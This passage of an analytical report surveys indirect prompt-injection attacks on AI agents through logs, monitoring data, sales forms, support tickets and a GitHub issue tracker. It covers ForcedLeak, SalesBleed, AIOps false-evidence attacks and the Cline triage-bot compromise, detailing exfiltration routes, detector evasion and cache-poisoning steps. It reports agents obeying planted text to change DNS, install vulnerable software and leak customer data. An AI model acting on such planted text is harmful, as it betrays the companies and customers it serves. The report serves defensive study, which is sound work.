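The word-for-word measure also misses cases where a model changes a planted command slightly before running it. Sonnet ran some other dangerous command in 31 of the 160 trials, but in none of the 50 trials on harmless logs. Shah attributes these commands to the planted text. Dangerous commands were detected with a list of text patterns that Shah calls brittle, so the count may include false alarms and miss some dangerous commands.

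The biggest gap is between testing a fixed set of texts and facing an attacker who can choose the text. Four months after Shah's tests, Tenet reported a 90% success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, a model Shah had also tested. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the attack, in which Tenet disguised instructions as a security scanner's finding in the User-Agent of a request that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked. In the main demonstration, an agent in the coding tool Cursor read the log and "fixed" the finding by changing the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to go. The change could send the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. In a separate demonstration on the monitoring service Datadog, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious package, although neither Claude model had run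 an attacker's code in Shah's tests.

The two studies differ in more than the wording. Shah used a purpose-built test program, while Tenet used a commercial coding agent with different tools and tested a different kind of harmful action. Tenet could also revise an attack after each refusal, whereas Shah wrote all the items in advance. The results therefore don't show which difference mattered, but they do show that Sonnet's zero did not hold in another setting. SC Media does not say how many trials the 90% covers.

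Attacks that worked on older models can also make newer ones look safer than they are. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier published results, which predicted that blunt orders to disregard previous instructions would make the model pass 92% of attacks as harmless. The measured figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. A benchmark containing only such orders would have given the model a perfect score, even though false claims of authority fooled it 68% of the time. Shah has published LogJack's items, so developers can now train their models to resist those specific attacks, which would make a 0% result from a later model harder to interpret.

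Eye Security's planted text reached OpenClaw's agent through the logs, but the agent recognised it, warned of a possible prompt injection and took no further action. Eye Security still reported the flaw because it expected that a determined attacker with enough time would write something more convincing. It advised OpenClaw's maintainers to clean or remove the two headers and to limit their length, and they patched the flaw before Eye Security published its findings.

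## False evidence in monitoring data given to operations and security agents

Text planted in monitoring data can cause harm even if it contains no instructions. Suppose a shop's website has gone down and an agent is reading the logs to find out why. An attacker could have planted in those logs an order to delete a database, or a false report that last night's software update caused the failure. An agent that ignores the order can still believe the report and, while doing its assigned job, reverse a harmless update and leave the real fault in place.

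*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) states that current defences assume an attack arrives as an instruction. DataSentinel, an academic detector, gives a model a known instruction along with the suspect text and flags the text if it stops the model from following that instruction. A false statement does not interfere with the instruction, so DataSentinel does not detect it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) raises a similar doubt about marking outside text as data, because a model that ignores instructions in marked text may still accept a claim in it as evidence.

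*Beyond Instruction Override* proposes judging planted text by its author's authority instead of its grammar. Outsiders exceed their authority when they give an order or make a false claim about a rule or system state they have no right to decide. A false claim about something the source is entitled to decide is ordinary misinformation. In a web log, for example, a browser is the proper source for its own name but not for whether an administrator approved the visit. A reader who knows the text came from the browser can discount the claim about the administrator, but needs independent evidence to catch a false browser name.

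Papers differ on whether false claims count as indirect prompt injection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats planted commands as one category of indirect prompt injection, and attributes the whole problem to models treating untrusted data as some other part of their context. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, lists attacks through prompts separately from compromised operational evidence.

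False claims mislead models in some cases but not others. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents that answered questions by searching a simulated internet. When the researchers put a single piece of misinformation at the top of the search results, accuracy fell sharply for every leading model they tested, although the agents had unrestricted access to truthful pages. The agents used their tools about as much as before and remained confident in their answers. By contrast, Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Thornton in which eight models reviewed code, and comments claiming that the code had already been audited did not significantly change their verdicts. The difference may be that these models could judge the code for themselves. An agent investigating an outage is between these two cases, since it depends heavily on records but can also query the running system.

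### False explanations for real outages

Dario Pasquini and colleagues at RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference, tested such agents in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a 2025 paper that appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, now mainly refers to agents that support or replace the staff on call when a service fails. In an interview for The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said these agents have administrator privileges and can install software or change how a network routes traffic.

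The researchers built their experiments on a Microsoft benchmark that provides agents, applications and incidents for the agents to solve. The attacker was an ordinary outside user with no access to the telemetry. Applications tend to log errors along with details supplied by the user's software, so the researchers sent requests that the application could not serve and put misleading text in those details. According to Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, an attacker needs no knowledge of the system's internals, the model, the AIOps product or the telemetry format.

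The team first tried standard injected commands, which almost never worked. It then wrote text that gave a false cause for the incident and a fix, such as replacing a piece of software with a version that has a known security hole. This worked 89.2% of the time on average across all the agents and models. It still worked 82% of the time against the most sophisticated agent running on GPT-4.1, the best model in the study.

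Pasquini calls the technique adversarial reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, like a robot vacuum that earns points for collecting dust and repeatedly drops and collects the same dust. In the adversarial version, the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agent's task is to resolve the incident, and Pasquini argues that it accepts a ready-made answer to avoid the work of reading all the telemetry.

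*SREGym* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that agents discount evidence against an idea they already hold. In this benchmark, agents diagnose and repair faults in running systems, with no attacker involved. Adding unrelated noise made diagnosis worse for every combination of agent and model. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it had nothing to do with the noise the agent was pursuing. Repair suffered less than diagnosis because agents tended to check their work and recover from wrong ideas. Such checks would help less against Pasquini's attack, which does its harm as soon as the agent installs the vulnerable version.

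The attacks got past Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's PromptGuard 2 every time, and past DataSentinel 85% of the time. Koetzle and Pasquini do not think these products are broken, only that the attacks differ too much from the ones the detectors were trained to recognise. DataSentinel may have done slightly better because the planted text recommended a fix as well as making a false claim, and a model can read a recommendation as an instruction. For the same reason, the study does not isolate the effect of false claims alone. It does show that an order the agents would have ignored by itself becomes very effective with a plausible reason attached.

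### Removing what outsiders wrote

The team's defence, AIOpsShield, removes the parts of the telemetry that users can influence, without trying to recognise attacks. It relies on developers writing an application's log messages in advance, with gaps for details that change. AIOpsShield finds the parts users can influence through taint analysis, a standard method of tracing where data comes from. It then turns each kind of message into a template without those parts, and the agent reads only the result. After a failed login, for instance, the agent would learn that the login failed but not what name the visitor typed.

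AIOpsShield keeps the outsider's words from reaching the agent, so it doesn't matter whether they contain instructions or false claims. Koetzle and Pasquini report that all their attacks failed against agents using AIOpsShield, and that these agents performed almost identically to unprotected ones.

The paper gives three reasons why AIOpsShield works, and the defence fails wherever one of them doesn't hold. First, an application produces a limited, predefined set of messages that attackers can't control. Second, those messages are regular enough for a program to find and remove the users' text. Third, the agent doesn't need that text to do its job. The paper describes the first two as easy to verify and tests the third by comparing agents with and without AIOpsShield.

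Error reports in Sentry don't meet the first condition, because an outsider can write the entire report and removing that text would leave very little to read. The third condition fails for faults that depend on what a user typed. If a form crashes only on surnames with an apostrophe, an agent that never sees surnames will struggle to find the cause. The comparison of protected and unprotected agents is good evidence for the kinds of incident in Microsoft's benchmark, but companies also face bugs like this one.

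AIOpsShield also leaves in place the events that outsiders cause, so a thousand failed logins still appear in the data after it removes the names. The noise in *SREGym* misled agents even though nobody was trying to deceive them. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini recommended sandboxing the agents and having a person confirm any high-stakes action, in addition to sanitising. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act by themselves, the kind that Pasquini's attack targets.

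*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a telemetry format for automated readers that keeps outside strings, such as error messages and parts of web addresses, structurally isolated from the rest of the data. The format is also meant to let an agent tell whether missing records mean that a system is healthy or that nobody was monitoring it. AIOpsShield can't help with that problem, because a gap in the records can mislead an agent even though it contains no text to remove.

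### Logs that intruders help to write

Security logs break AIOpsShield's third condition. When someone attempts an SQL injection, the attack is in the text they submit, so a template that removed the text would remove the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang call these logs records of adversarial interaction. Attackers write part of the log that is supposed to expose them, and they have an obvious reason to mislead whoever reads it.

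The problem is more extreme in digital forensics, the examination of seized computers and phones. Breitinger and colleagues note that the suspect often controls most of the material and that the examiner must read it closely. They demonstrated an attack in which text planted on a device changed the conclusion a model reported. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. Because of this bias, an attacker only has to make the model produce an answer that the examiner will accept without much scrutiny.

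Pandey and Bhujang tested how much simple precautions help gpt-4o-mini when it has to read such text. The table gives the success rates by task for the two kinds of planted text that worked, false claims of authority and imitations of the log. The plain setup has no precautions. The marked setup labels each field as untrusted, the filtered setup adds a filter that replaces suspicious keywords, and the restricted setup combines marking with a fixed set of answers. In the advice task, planted text counted as successful if the model recommended doing nothing about a real attack.

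| Setup | Labels: false authority | Labels: imitated log | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: imitated log | Advice: false authority | Advice: imitated log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Marked | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Filtered | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Restricted | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

No setup was best in every case. Marking the fields worked well against false authority in labels, but it barely changed how often text imitating the log influenced the model's advice. The keyword filter worked much better against that imitation. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because most of these rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

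Blunt orders failed in the same study, which provides an unplanned control because it shows that gpt-4o-mini could recognise the synthetic attacks when the planted text had no effect on it. The texts with false authority also included a request for a harmless label, so they too combined an order with a lie, and the claim of authority probably made the difference.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording where each field came from and making the model cite the fields that support any finding that activity is harmless. They would also bar the model from recommending inaction unless a program can check the evidence. This record has to be more than text in the log, because an attacker can forge that too. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an earlier study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check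 would otherwise have flagged. They propose that the software around the model attach the source label when a tool returns its result.

Manivannan and Alharthi's investigation system groups cloud events into sessions using only fields that the cloud provider fills in, such as the credential and the source address. The system keeps text chosen by an intruder, which can still influence the written report but can't affect which events are grouped together.

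### Cover stories against newer models

The results for GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence of how the best models would perform, because it is poor at this work even when nobody has planted false evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini classified 75% correctly and missed seven of the attacks, while GPT-5 classified 98% correctly. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.4% and GPT-5 scored 97.1%.

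In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested two newer models, Google's Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Canale simulated a large company based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Ordinary software combined weak warning signs into alerts, and the model then decided which alerts to close and which to pass to human analysts. The model had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data.

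Fixed texts that read like instructions hardly ever worked. They made flash-lite close one case that it would otherwise have passed on, and had no effect on Gemini 4. Canale then had another model play an attacker that saw each verdict and revised its text after every failure. The texts that succeeded were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised the activity. Flash-lite accepted one on the first attempt in 22% of cases, and within eight attempts in 56%. Gemini 4 accepted one on the first attempt in 17% of cases, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

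These percentages leave out cases that the models closed without any planted text, which were 19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4. The 17% for Gemini 4 is therefore only about four cases, and the attacker had half as many attempts as against flash-lite, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much safer Gemini 4 is. But the results match those of Pasquini's team and of Pandey and Bhujang, who used older models and different tasks. In all three studies, bare orders did little or nothing, and plausible claims worked much more often. Canale points out that a cover story is itself data, so telling a model to treat a field as data can't stop it.

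Both models also made serious mistakes even without an attacker's text to mislead them. When they judged every alert, Gemini 4 left analysts with no alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, and flash-lite did so for 17. Canale therefore limited the model's authority in advance. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it reported high confidence. In three simulations the software detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and with Gemini 4 the other 25 reached them too.

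The attacker that revised its cover stories also failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in this system. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. Seven attacks is a small sample, and in three new simulations without cover stories, Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement.

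This protection depends on having many records that the attacker didn't write. Canale's simulated company logs everything and can link every event to a person or machine, which few real companies can do. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory come from a single source and have no such links. When false alarms were limited to a number analysts could handle, Canale's detection software found the activity of the laboratory's test attackers in these records only once.

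## Sales forms and support tickets read by business agents

AIOpsShield can strip outsiders' words from telemetry because an agent can usually investigate an outage without them. But sales forms and support tickets consist almost entirely of outsiders' words. Companies put these forms on their websites because they want strangers to write to them. Some companies now have agents read some of these messages, and connect those agents to a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales and support staff keep contacts, deals and correspondence. A stranger's message can then reach an agent that can look up every other customer.

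### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells CRM software and Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work on a company's customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves whatever a visitor types into a public form as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Visitors don't need a Salesforce account to submit the form. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees and the targets of marketing campaigns as typical users. In September 2025 the Israeli start-up Noma Security announced ForcedLeak, an attack in which a single submission made Agentforce send out data about other leads.

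Noma first looked for a field with enough room for instructions. Its report, which Nytro (2025) copied to a security forum in *ForcedLeak*, lists limits of 40 to 80 characters for the name, company and email fields. The description field accepts 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words.

Noma also asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. Agentforce answered correctly, which Noma took as a sign that the agent's boundaries were too loose. That is weak evidence, because the theft of the customer list depended on the records the agent could look up rather than the subjects it would discuss.

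The planted text did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce about that lead. Noma also wrote the employee's request, which told Agentforce to check the lead, answer the questions in it and draft an email giving the person the results. A salesperson could easily ask for this, but the wording suited the attack because Noma had phrased most of its planted text as questions. Some were harmless, and one asked for the email addresses of the leads in the system.

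Agentforce was therefore partly doing what the employee had asked. A human salesperson given the same job would have known that they could tell a prospect about prices but not give them a list of the other prospects. Noma's report doesn't say how often the attack worked, or whether it would have worked if the employee had only asked for a summary.

The planted text included instructions for Agentforce to leak the addresses by ending its reply with an image whose URL contained them. A browser loads an image by requesting it from the server named in the URL, so displaying the reply would send the addresses to whoever ran that server. The employee didn't have to click anything, unlike with the phishing link that Tenable planted in Gemini's log summaries.

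Salesforce guarded against this with a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images from. The policy listed more than 20 domains, but the registration of one had lapsed, and Noma bought that domain for $5. It was still on the list, so the browser treated Noma's server as one of Salesforce's trusted sites. According to Noma, the theft would have been impossible without this step. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) follows Noma's account closely.

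Noma ran the attack against a Salesforce system it had set up for the purpose and showed that email addresses could leak. It also warned that an attacker might alter customer records or move into other connected systems, but did not demonstrate either.

### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had recovered the expired domain and put its other fixes in place by 8 September. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

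Salesforce's main fix was to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and Einstein, its other AI service. An administrator must now approve any outside address before an agent can call it or include it in a reply, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains. This creates some work for customers. Salesforce's instructions for a related assistant, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, say that it removes web addresses by default. A company that has connected Google Drive must also add Google's address to the list before the assistant can make full use of its files.

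The fix restricted where data could go, but anyone could still submit the form, and an agent could still read 42,000 characters from a stranger alongside the company's customer records. Salesforce described the list as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection" in a notice quoted by The Hacker News (2025), which assumes that some injections will succeed.

Noma's report listed four weaknesses: the agent could query too much, nobody cleaned the text that outsiders submitted, the list of trusted domains was out of date, and employees' requests were easy to predict. Salesforce's announced changes dealt with the outdated domain list. Noma left the problem of uncleaned text largely to customers, advising them to check new submissions for planted instructions and to search their existing leads. The search mattered because Salesforce's fix did not remove text that attackers had already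 submitted.

The form is meant for strangers, so Salesforce could hardly have closed it to them. A shorter description field would have left less room for complicated instructions, but Noma's successful text was only a few sentences long.

Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Labs had found earlier in a Microsoft product. Ravia called such flaws endemic to agents that retrieve stored material before they answer, and expected more in popular products.

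### The same form, with other ways out

In April 2026, seven months after the earlier fix, Capsule Security announced another Agentforce flaw, PipeLeak. Like the earlier flaw, it began with text that an unauthenticated visitor typed into a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the agent treated the text as trusted instructions and returned lead data by email.

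The list of trusted addresses did not apply to PipeLeak, because it governs web addresses and the agent sent the data with an email tool that its owner had given it. The attack shows that instructions in the form still worked on the agent and that the list covered only one of the agent's ways of sending data out. It does not show that the list had failed. Noma was right that its own attack needed the expired domain, but an attacker with access to another tool did not need it.

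Salesforce again restricted how data could leave. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the company "remediated the specific scenario described" and made agents ask a person for confirmation before sending email, unless the customer changes that default. Confirmation would stop an agent from emailing a customer list to an unknown address while its user is doing something else. It helps less if the user expects the email. The employee in Noma's test had asked for an email to the lead, and would have had to read the draft to notice that it contained other people's details. A company that wants its agent to answer enquiries overnight also has a reason to turn confirmation off.

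SalesBleed, which the security company Zenity published on 24 September 2026, started from the same Web-to-Lead form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the planted text made an agent look up company names and deal sizes, then send them out in a way that bypassed the original fix, the trusted-address control. Zenity used DNS lookups, which pass the requested name to whoever runs that domain, so a name that contains stolen data can deliver it even if no page or image loads.

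Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026. Salesforce finished repairing the control on 18 August, and the repair again dealt with how data left. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that an outsider could use the same route to make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, which employees would see coming from their own company's agent. Such an attack can do harm inside the company before any data leaves.

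Salesforce's repairs each stopped a working attack by blocking a way to send data out. An attacker who can't get data out gains much less from controlling an agent, and an agent has a limited number of ways to send it, whereas an attacker can phrase an instruction in unlimited ways. But within a year researchers had extracted data through an image, an email and a DNS lookup, each time using instructions submitted through the form. Connecting another tool also gives the agent more ways to send data out.

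### Microsoft's version of the problem

Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and named it ShareLeak. An outside attacker entered text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and collecting information. The text caused the agent to run actions its owner had connected to Copilot and send customer data to an address the attacker controlled. The agent did this with permissions its owner had granted for processing forms. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) treats ShareLeak and PipeLeak as one kind of failure, in which instructions in a form override what the system's owner intended.

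Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft also listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 7.5. ForcedLeak, which also used a form to extract customer data, scored 9.4. The difference is a poor guide to which was worse, because Noma scored its own discovery and Microsoft scored a flaw in its own product.

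Claw Times also says that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent data theft. This claim is not enough to conclude that the patch failed, because Claw Times is a secondary summary and Security Boulevard reports only that Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

Microsoft had already dealt with an attack on Copilot Studio in 2025, when Zenity built an agent on the platform and extracted data from it without any action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that Microsoft had not explained the fix. Their own tests suggested that it relied mainly on classifiers that recognise prompt injections and had blocked their particular text. If so, Microsoft had tried to stop planted instructions from reaching the agent, whereas Salesforce had concentrated on preventing data from being sent out. ShareLeak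 shows that the earlier fix had not ended form-based attacks on Copilot Studio, though Capsule may have used a route that those classifiers never covered.

### Tickets that return the answer

An attacker who submits a sales form cannot see what happens to it, and has to find some other way to get data out of the company. With a support ticket, the attacker can read the replies, including any private data an agent writes in them.

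In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for other companies' applications. It set up an application that let customers submit support tickets and stored them in the same database as private data. Row Level Security, a feature that controls which rows of a table each user can see, prevented customers from reading one another's records. A developer then connected the coding tool Cursor to the database through Supabase's MCP server. Cursor's agent had full access to the database, and Row Level Security did not restrict it.

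General Analysis planted instructions in a ticket and waited for the developer to ask the agent to look at the tickets. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent then read private data from the database and wrote it into a text field visible to the attacker. Every query it sent was valid and came from an authorised connection, so defences against SQL injection had no malformed query to correct.

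Supabase calls this a "Stored Prompt Injection", a name that recalls stored cross-site scripting. It acknowledges that General Analysis used the Supabase MCP server with the default settings in its demonstration, which is evidence that General Analysis had not made the database unusually easy to attack.

General Analysis headlined its post "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database". The headline accurately describes what the agent could reach, but it omits two conditions: the application kept outsiders' tickets in the same database as its secrets, and a developer used a fully privileged agent to read the tickets. Neither condition is unusual, since small applications often have one database and a developer investigating a complaint has good reason to open the ticket.

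Supabase's developers replied that they were working on finer permissions that would let customers choose which Supabase services an agent can use and whether it can write to them. They also promised clearer warnings in the documentation and a model to detect injections, though they acknowledged that such detectors are imperfect. They complained that General Analysis had not followed their disclosure process or answered their messages.

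The MCP server also has a read-only mode, in which it queries the database as a user that cannot change anything. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. The agent would still have read the planted text and could still have read the private data, so read-only mode protects the data only if the agent has no other tool that can send it out. A developer who wants the agent to repair records cannot use read-only mode.

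Cato Networks (2025), a network security company, had published a very similar demonstration against the software company Atlassian on 19 June 2025. Many organisations run their help desks on Atlassian's Jira Service Management, which lets outsiders open tickets. Atlassian had introduced an MCP server only the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

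In Cato's test, an outsider submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee used an AI action on the ticket that was connected to Atlassian's server, the agent carried out the instructions with the employee's permissions. It could copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider would read it, or change data inside the company's systems. Cato wrote that the attacker "effectively uses the internal user as a proxy". The outsider never logged in as the employee and didn't need to know who the employee was.

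The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the pattern a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Zenity's list of what made SalesBleed possible is nearly the same. In the Atlassian case, a single MCP server supplied all three elements. Atlassian advertised the server as a way to summarise work, create issues and carry out multi-step tasks, which are things a help desk would want it to do.

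In a note to customers about MCP, Atlassian says that letting agents act on people's behalf "carries inherent risks" and that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. Atlassian presents these as risks of using MCP clients, which customers choose and run themselves. Sentry took a similar position on forged error reports, and the same objection applies here. Atlassian controls the server that supplies the ticket and knows whether an outsider or an employee opened it.

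Cato's remedy was a set of rules that its own customers can use to inspect and control AI tools. Cato's commercial interest, like Tenet's in runtime protection, doesn't invalidate the demonstration, but it is a reason to look for other opinions on the remedy.

### The submitter's rights and the employee's rights

As in Tenet's Sentry tests, the attacker didn't have to bypass a permission check. Salesforce let an employee's agent read leads because employees are allowed to read them, and Supabase answered a developer's agent because the developer had given the agent full access. An attacker who was only allowed to write one record could therefore use the agent to read all the others.

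This gap is much older than AI agents. Support staff have always been able to see more than the people who write to them, and a persuasive caller can sometimes talk an employee into giving away a customer's details. But the employee knows that the request came from the caller and can judge whether the caller is entitled to the answer. Access control checks only the account making the query, so companies have relied on the employee's judgement, probably without thinking of it as a security control. When an agent reads the messages instead, it has to make that judgement. Like Hardy's compiler, it uses its own authority to act on somebody else's text.

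The damage depends more on what the agent can access than on the attacker's skill. Zenity's researchers planted instructions to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but pointed out that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical company includes accounts and contacts. The email addresses Noma obtained likewise don't show how much an attacker could take. A company would learn more about its own exposure by listing what its agent can read than from either result.

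TechNadu links Salesforce's trusted-address rule to the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Salesforce applied it to web addresses, and a company could also apply it to records. An agent that answers one prospect's questions needs that prospect's record and some product information, but not the other leads. An agent that checks for duplicate leads needs those too, and a company that sets up a single assistant for all its sales staff will probably give it access to everything any of them might ask for.

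Support tickets allow a more precise solution, in principle, because the customer who writes one usually has an account, and the agent can handle the ticket with only that customer's permissions. In the Supabase demonstration, Row Level Security already defined what each customer could see. If the agent had used the attacker's permissions, the database would have returned only the attacker's own data, whatever the ticket contained.

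Limiting an agent to the rights of the person who wrote the text it reads works less well when a developer asks about a month of complaints from hundreds of customers, since no single author's rights fit the task. It doesn't work at all for a Web-to-Lead form. The person who fills it in has no account and no right to read anything, so an agent with the same rights could not open the lead.

The gap also depends on which agent opens the ticket. Snyk (2025), which sells security tools for developers, reports that in August 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity showed that instructions arriving through a Jira MCP server could compromise Cursor, a coding agent. A help-desk agent that obeys a planted instruction can expose customers' records. A coding agent may also have access to the credentials on a developer's computer, and the people who run the help desk may not know that a developer has connected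 one to the ticket system.

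## The Cline compromise: a public issue tracker read by an AI triage bot

The attacks on Sentry, Gemini and Agentforce were researchers' demonstrations, but in February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding assistant that developers install in their code editor or run from the command line. The release stayed online for about eight hours. The person used a stolen publishing credential. An AI agent was reading the issues on Cline's public GitHub tracker, which are reports that anyone with a free account can post, and the theft probably began with one of them.

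### Letting an agent sort the issues

Triage means labelling new issues, asking for missing details and answering the simple ones. Cline's maintainers gave this work to an AI agent on 21 December 2025. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), they wanted to automate the first response and reduce their own workload.

The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job on a temporary machine when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. These jobs traditionally run fixed steps, such as tests, but Cline's job used a ready-made component from Anthropic that puts the issue's details into a prompt and runs the Claude Code agent.

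By default, only people with write access to a repository (permission to change its contents) can start Anthropic's component. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), part of the component's documentation, describes a setting that removes this requirement, but marks it as risky and reserves it for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as adding labels. A triage agent practically needs the setting, because most people who report bugs have no write access. Cline turned it on for every GitHub user and also let the agent run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

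Cline's maintainers were not unusually careless in choosing the setting. Anthropic's own example triage job had the setting turned on, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a project that copied the example would have opened its agent to strangers. RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that attackers were already exploiting variants of this misconfiguration before that research appeared in June.

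Microsoft (2026) also found people planting instructions in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One person hid them in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer would have seen an ordinary report while the model read the raw text. Another targeted a copy of a large documentation project, probably for practice. The planted text was written as a feature request and got the agent to propose a change containing a hidden script. If a maintainer had accepted the change, it would have exposed the documentation's readers to stored cross-site scripting.

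By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's component removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands whenever outsiders could start the job. Microsoft found a bypass, which Anthropic fixed in May.

### From an issue title to the release credentials

Khan, a security researcher, noticed Cline's triage job in late December. The job inserted each issue's title into Claude's prompt, so instructions in a title would reach Claude. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using a title that presented installing a certain package as necessary before triage. Claude Opus 4.5 "happily executed the payload in all test attempts", though Khan does not give the number of attempts. As in Tenet's tests on Sentry users, the package ran its own code during installation, before Claude could inspect it.

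On its own, this would have done limited damage. Cline had restricted what the triage job could do on GitHub, and the only secret the job held directly was the key its Claude usage was billed to. Other jobs held the credentials for publishing releases. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026), a short note on Khan's post, points to the shared cache as the way to get from the triage job to those jobs.

GitHub's cache keeps files that jobs would otherwise have to download again. Every job on a repository's main branch can read from and write to the same cache, even if it doesn't need one. Cline's triage job therefore shared a cache with the jobs that published its nightly releases, which were automated test builds. An attacker who controlled the triage job could leave altered files in the cache. A nightly release job would then load them and run the attacker's code while holding the publishing credentials.

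GitHub does not allow a job to overwrite a file in the cache, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used files when a repository exceeds its storage limit, so an attacker could add junk until the genuine files were deleted. GitHub used to clear the excess only once a day. In November 2025, a month before Cline added its triage agent, GitHub began clearing it immediately, so an attacker could force out the genuine files within minutes.

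The job that published Cline's production releases, the versions most people use, loaded nothing from the cache. That precaution failed because the nightly credentials could also publish production releases. The two stores for editor extensions issue credentials to a publisher, and the same publisher owned both the nightly and production extensions. npm can limit credentials to a package, but Cline published the nightly and production releases of its command-line program as one package.

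Khan reports reproducing only the first step, the planted title. Khan bases the rest of the argument on Cline's public configuration and on having used the cache technique in research on other projects.

### The token that Cline did not revoke

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, one of them to the chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job about half an hour later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

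Cline wrote to Khan the next day that it had also replaced the relevant credentials, and that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. That approval protects only releases that go through Cline's own process, and anyone with a valid npm publishing token can upload a release without going through it.

On the same day, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan that they had Cline's credentials for npm and OpenVSX (one of the extension stores) and that these still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. Cline also said that it had checked every release from 21 December to 9 February and found no unauthorised ones. That check could not have revealed a stolen token that nobody had used yet.

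At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline then corrected its earlier assurance in another message to Khan: "The wrong token was deleted, and the exposed one remained active." It conceded that Khan had been right to warn that some credentials might still be valid. It said it should have investigated more carefully and called its slow response to the January report unacceptable.

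The unauthorised release needed only the token, and the evidence suggests that the thief had taken it before Khan published. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, writes that the unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's publication, but the triage job no longer existed by then.

### What the unauthorised release did

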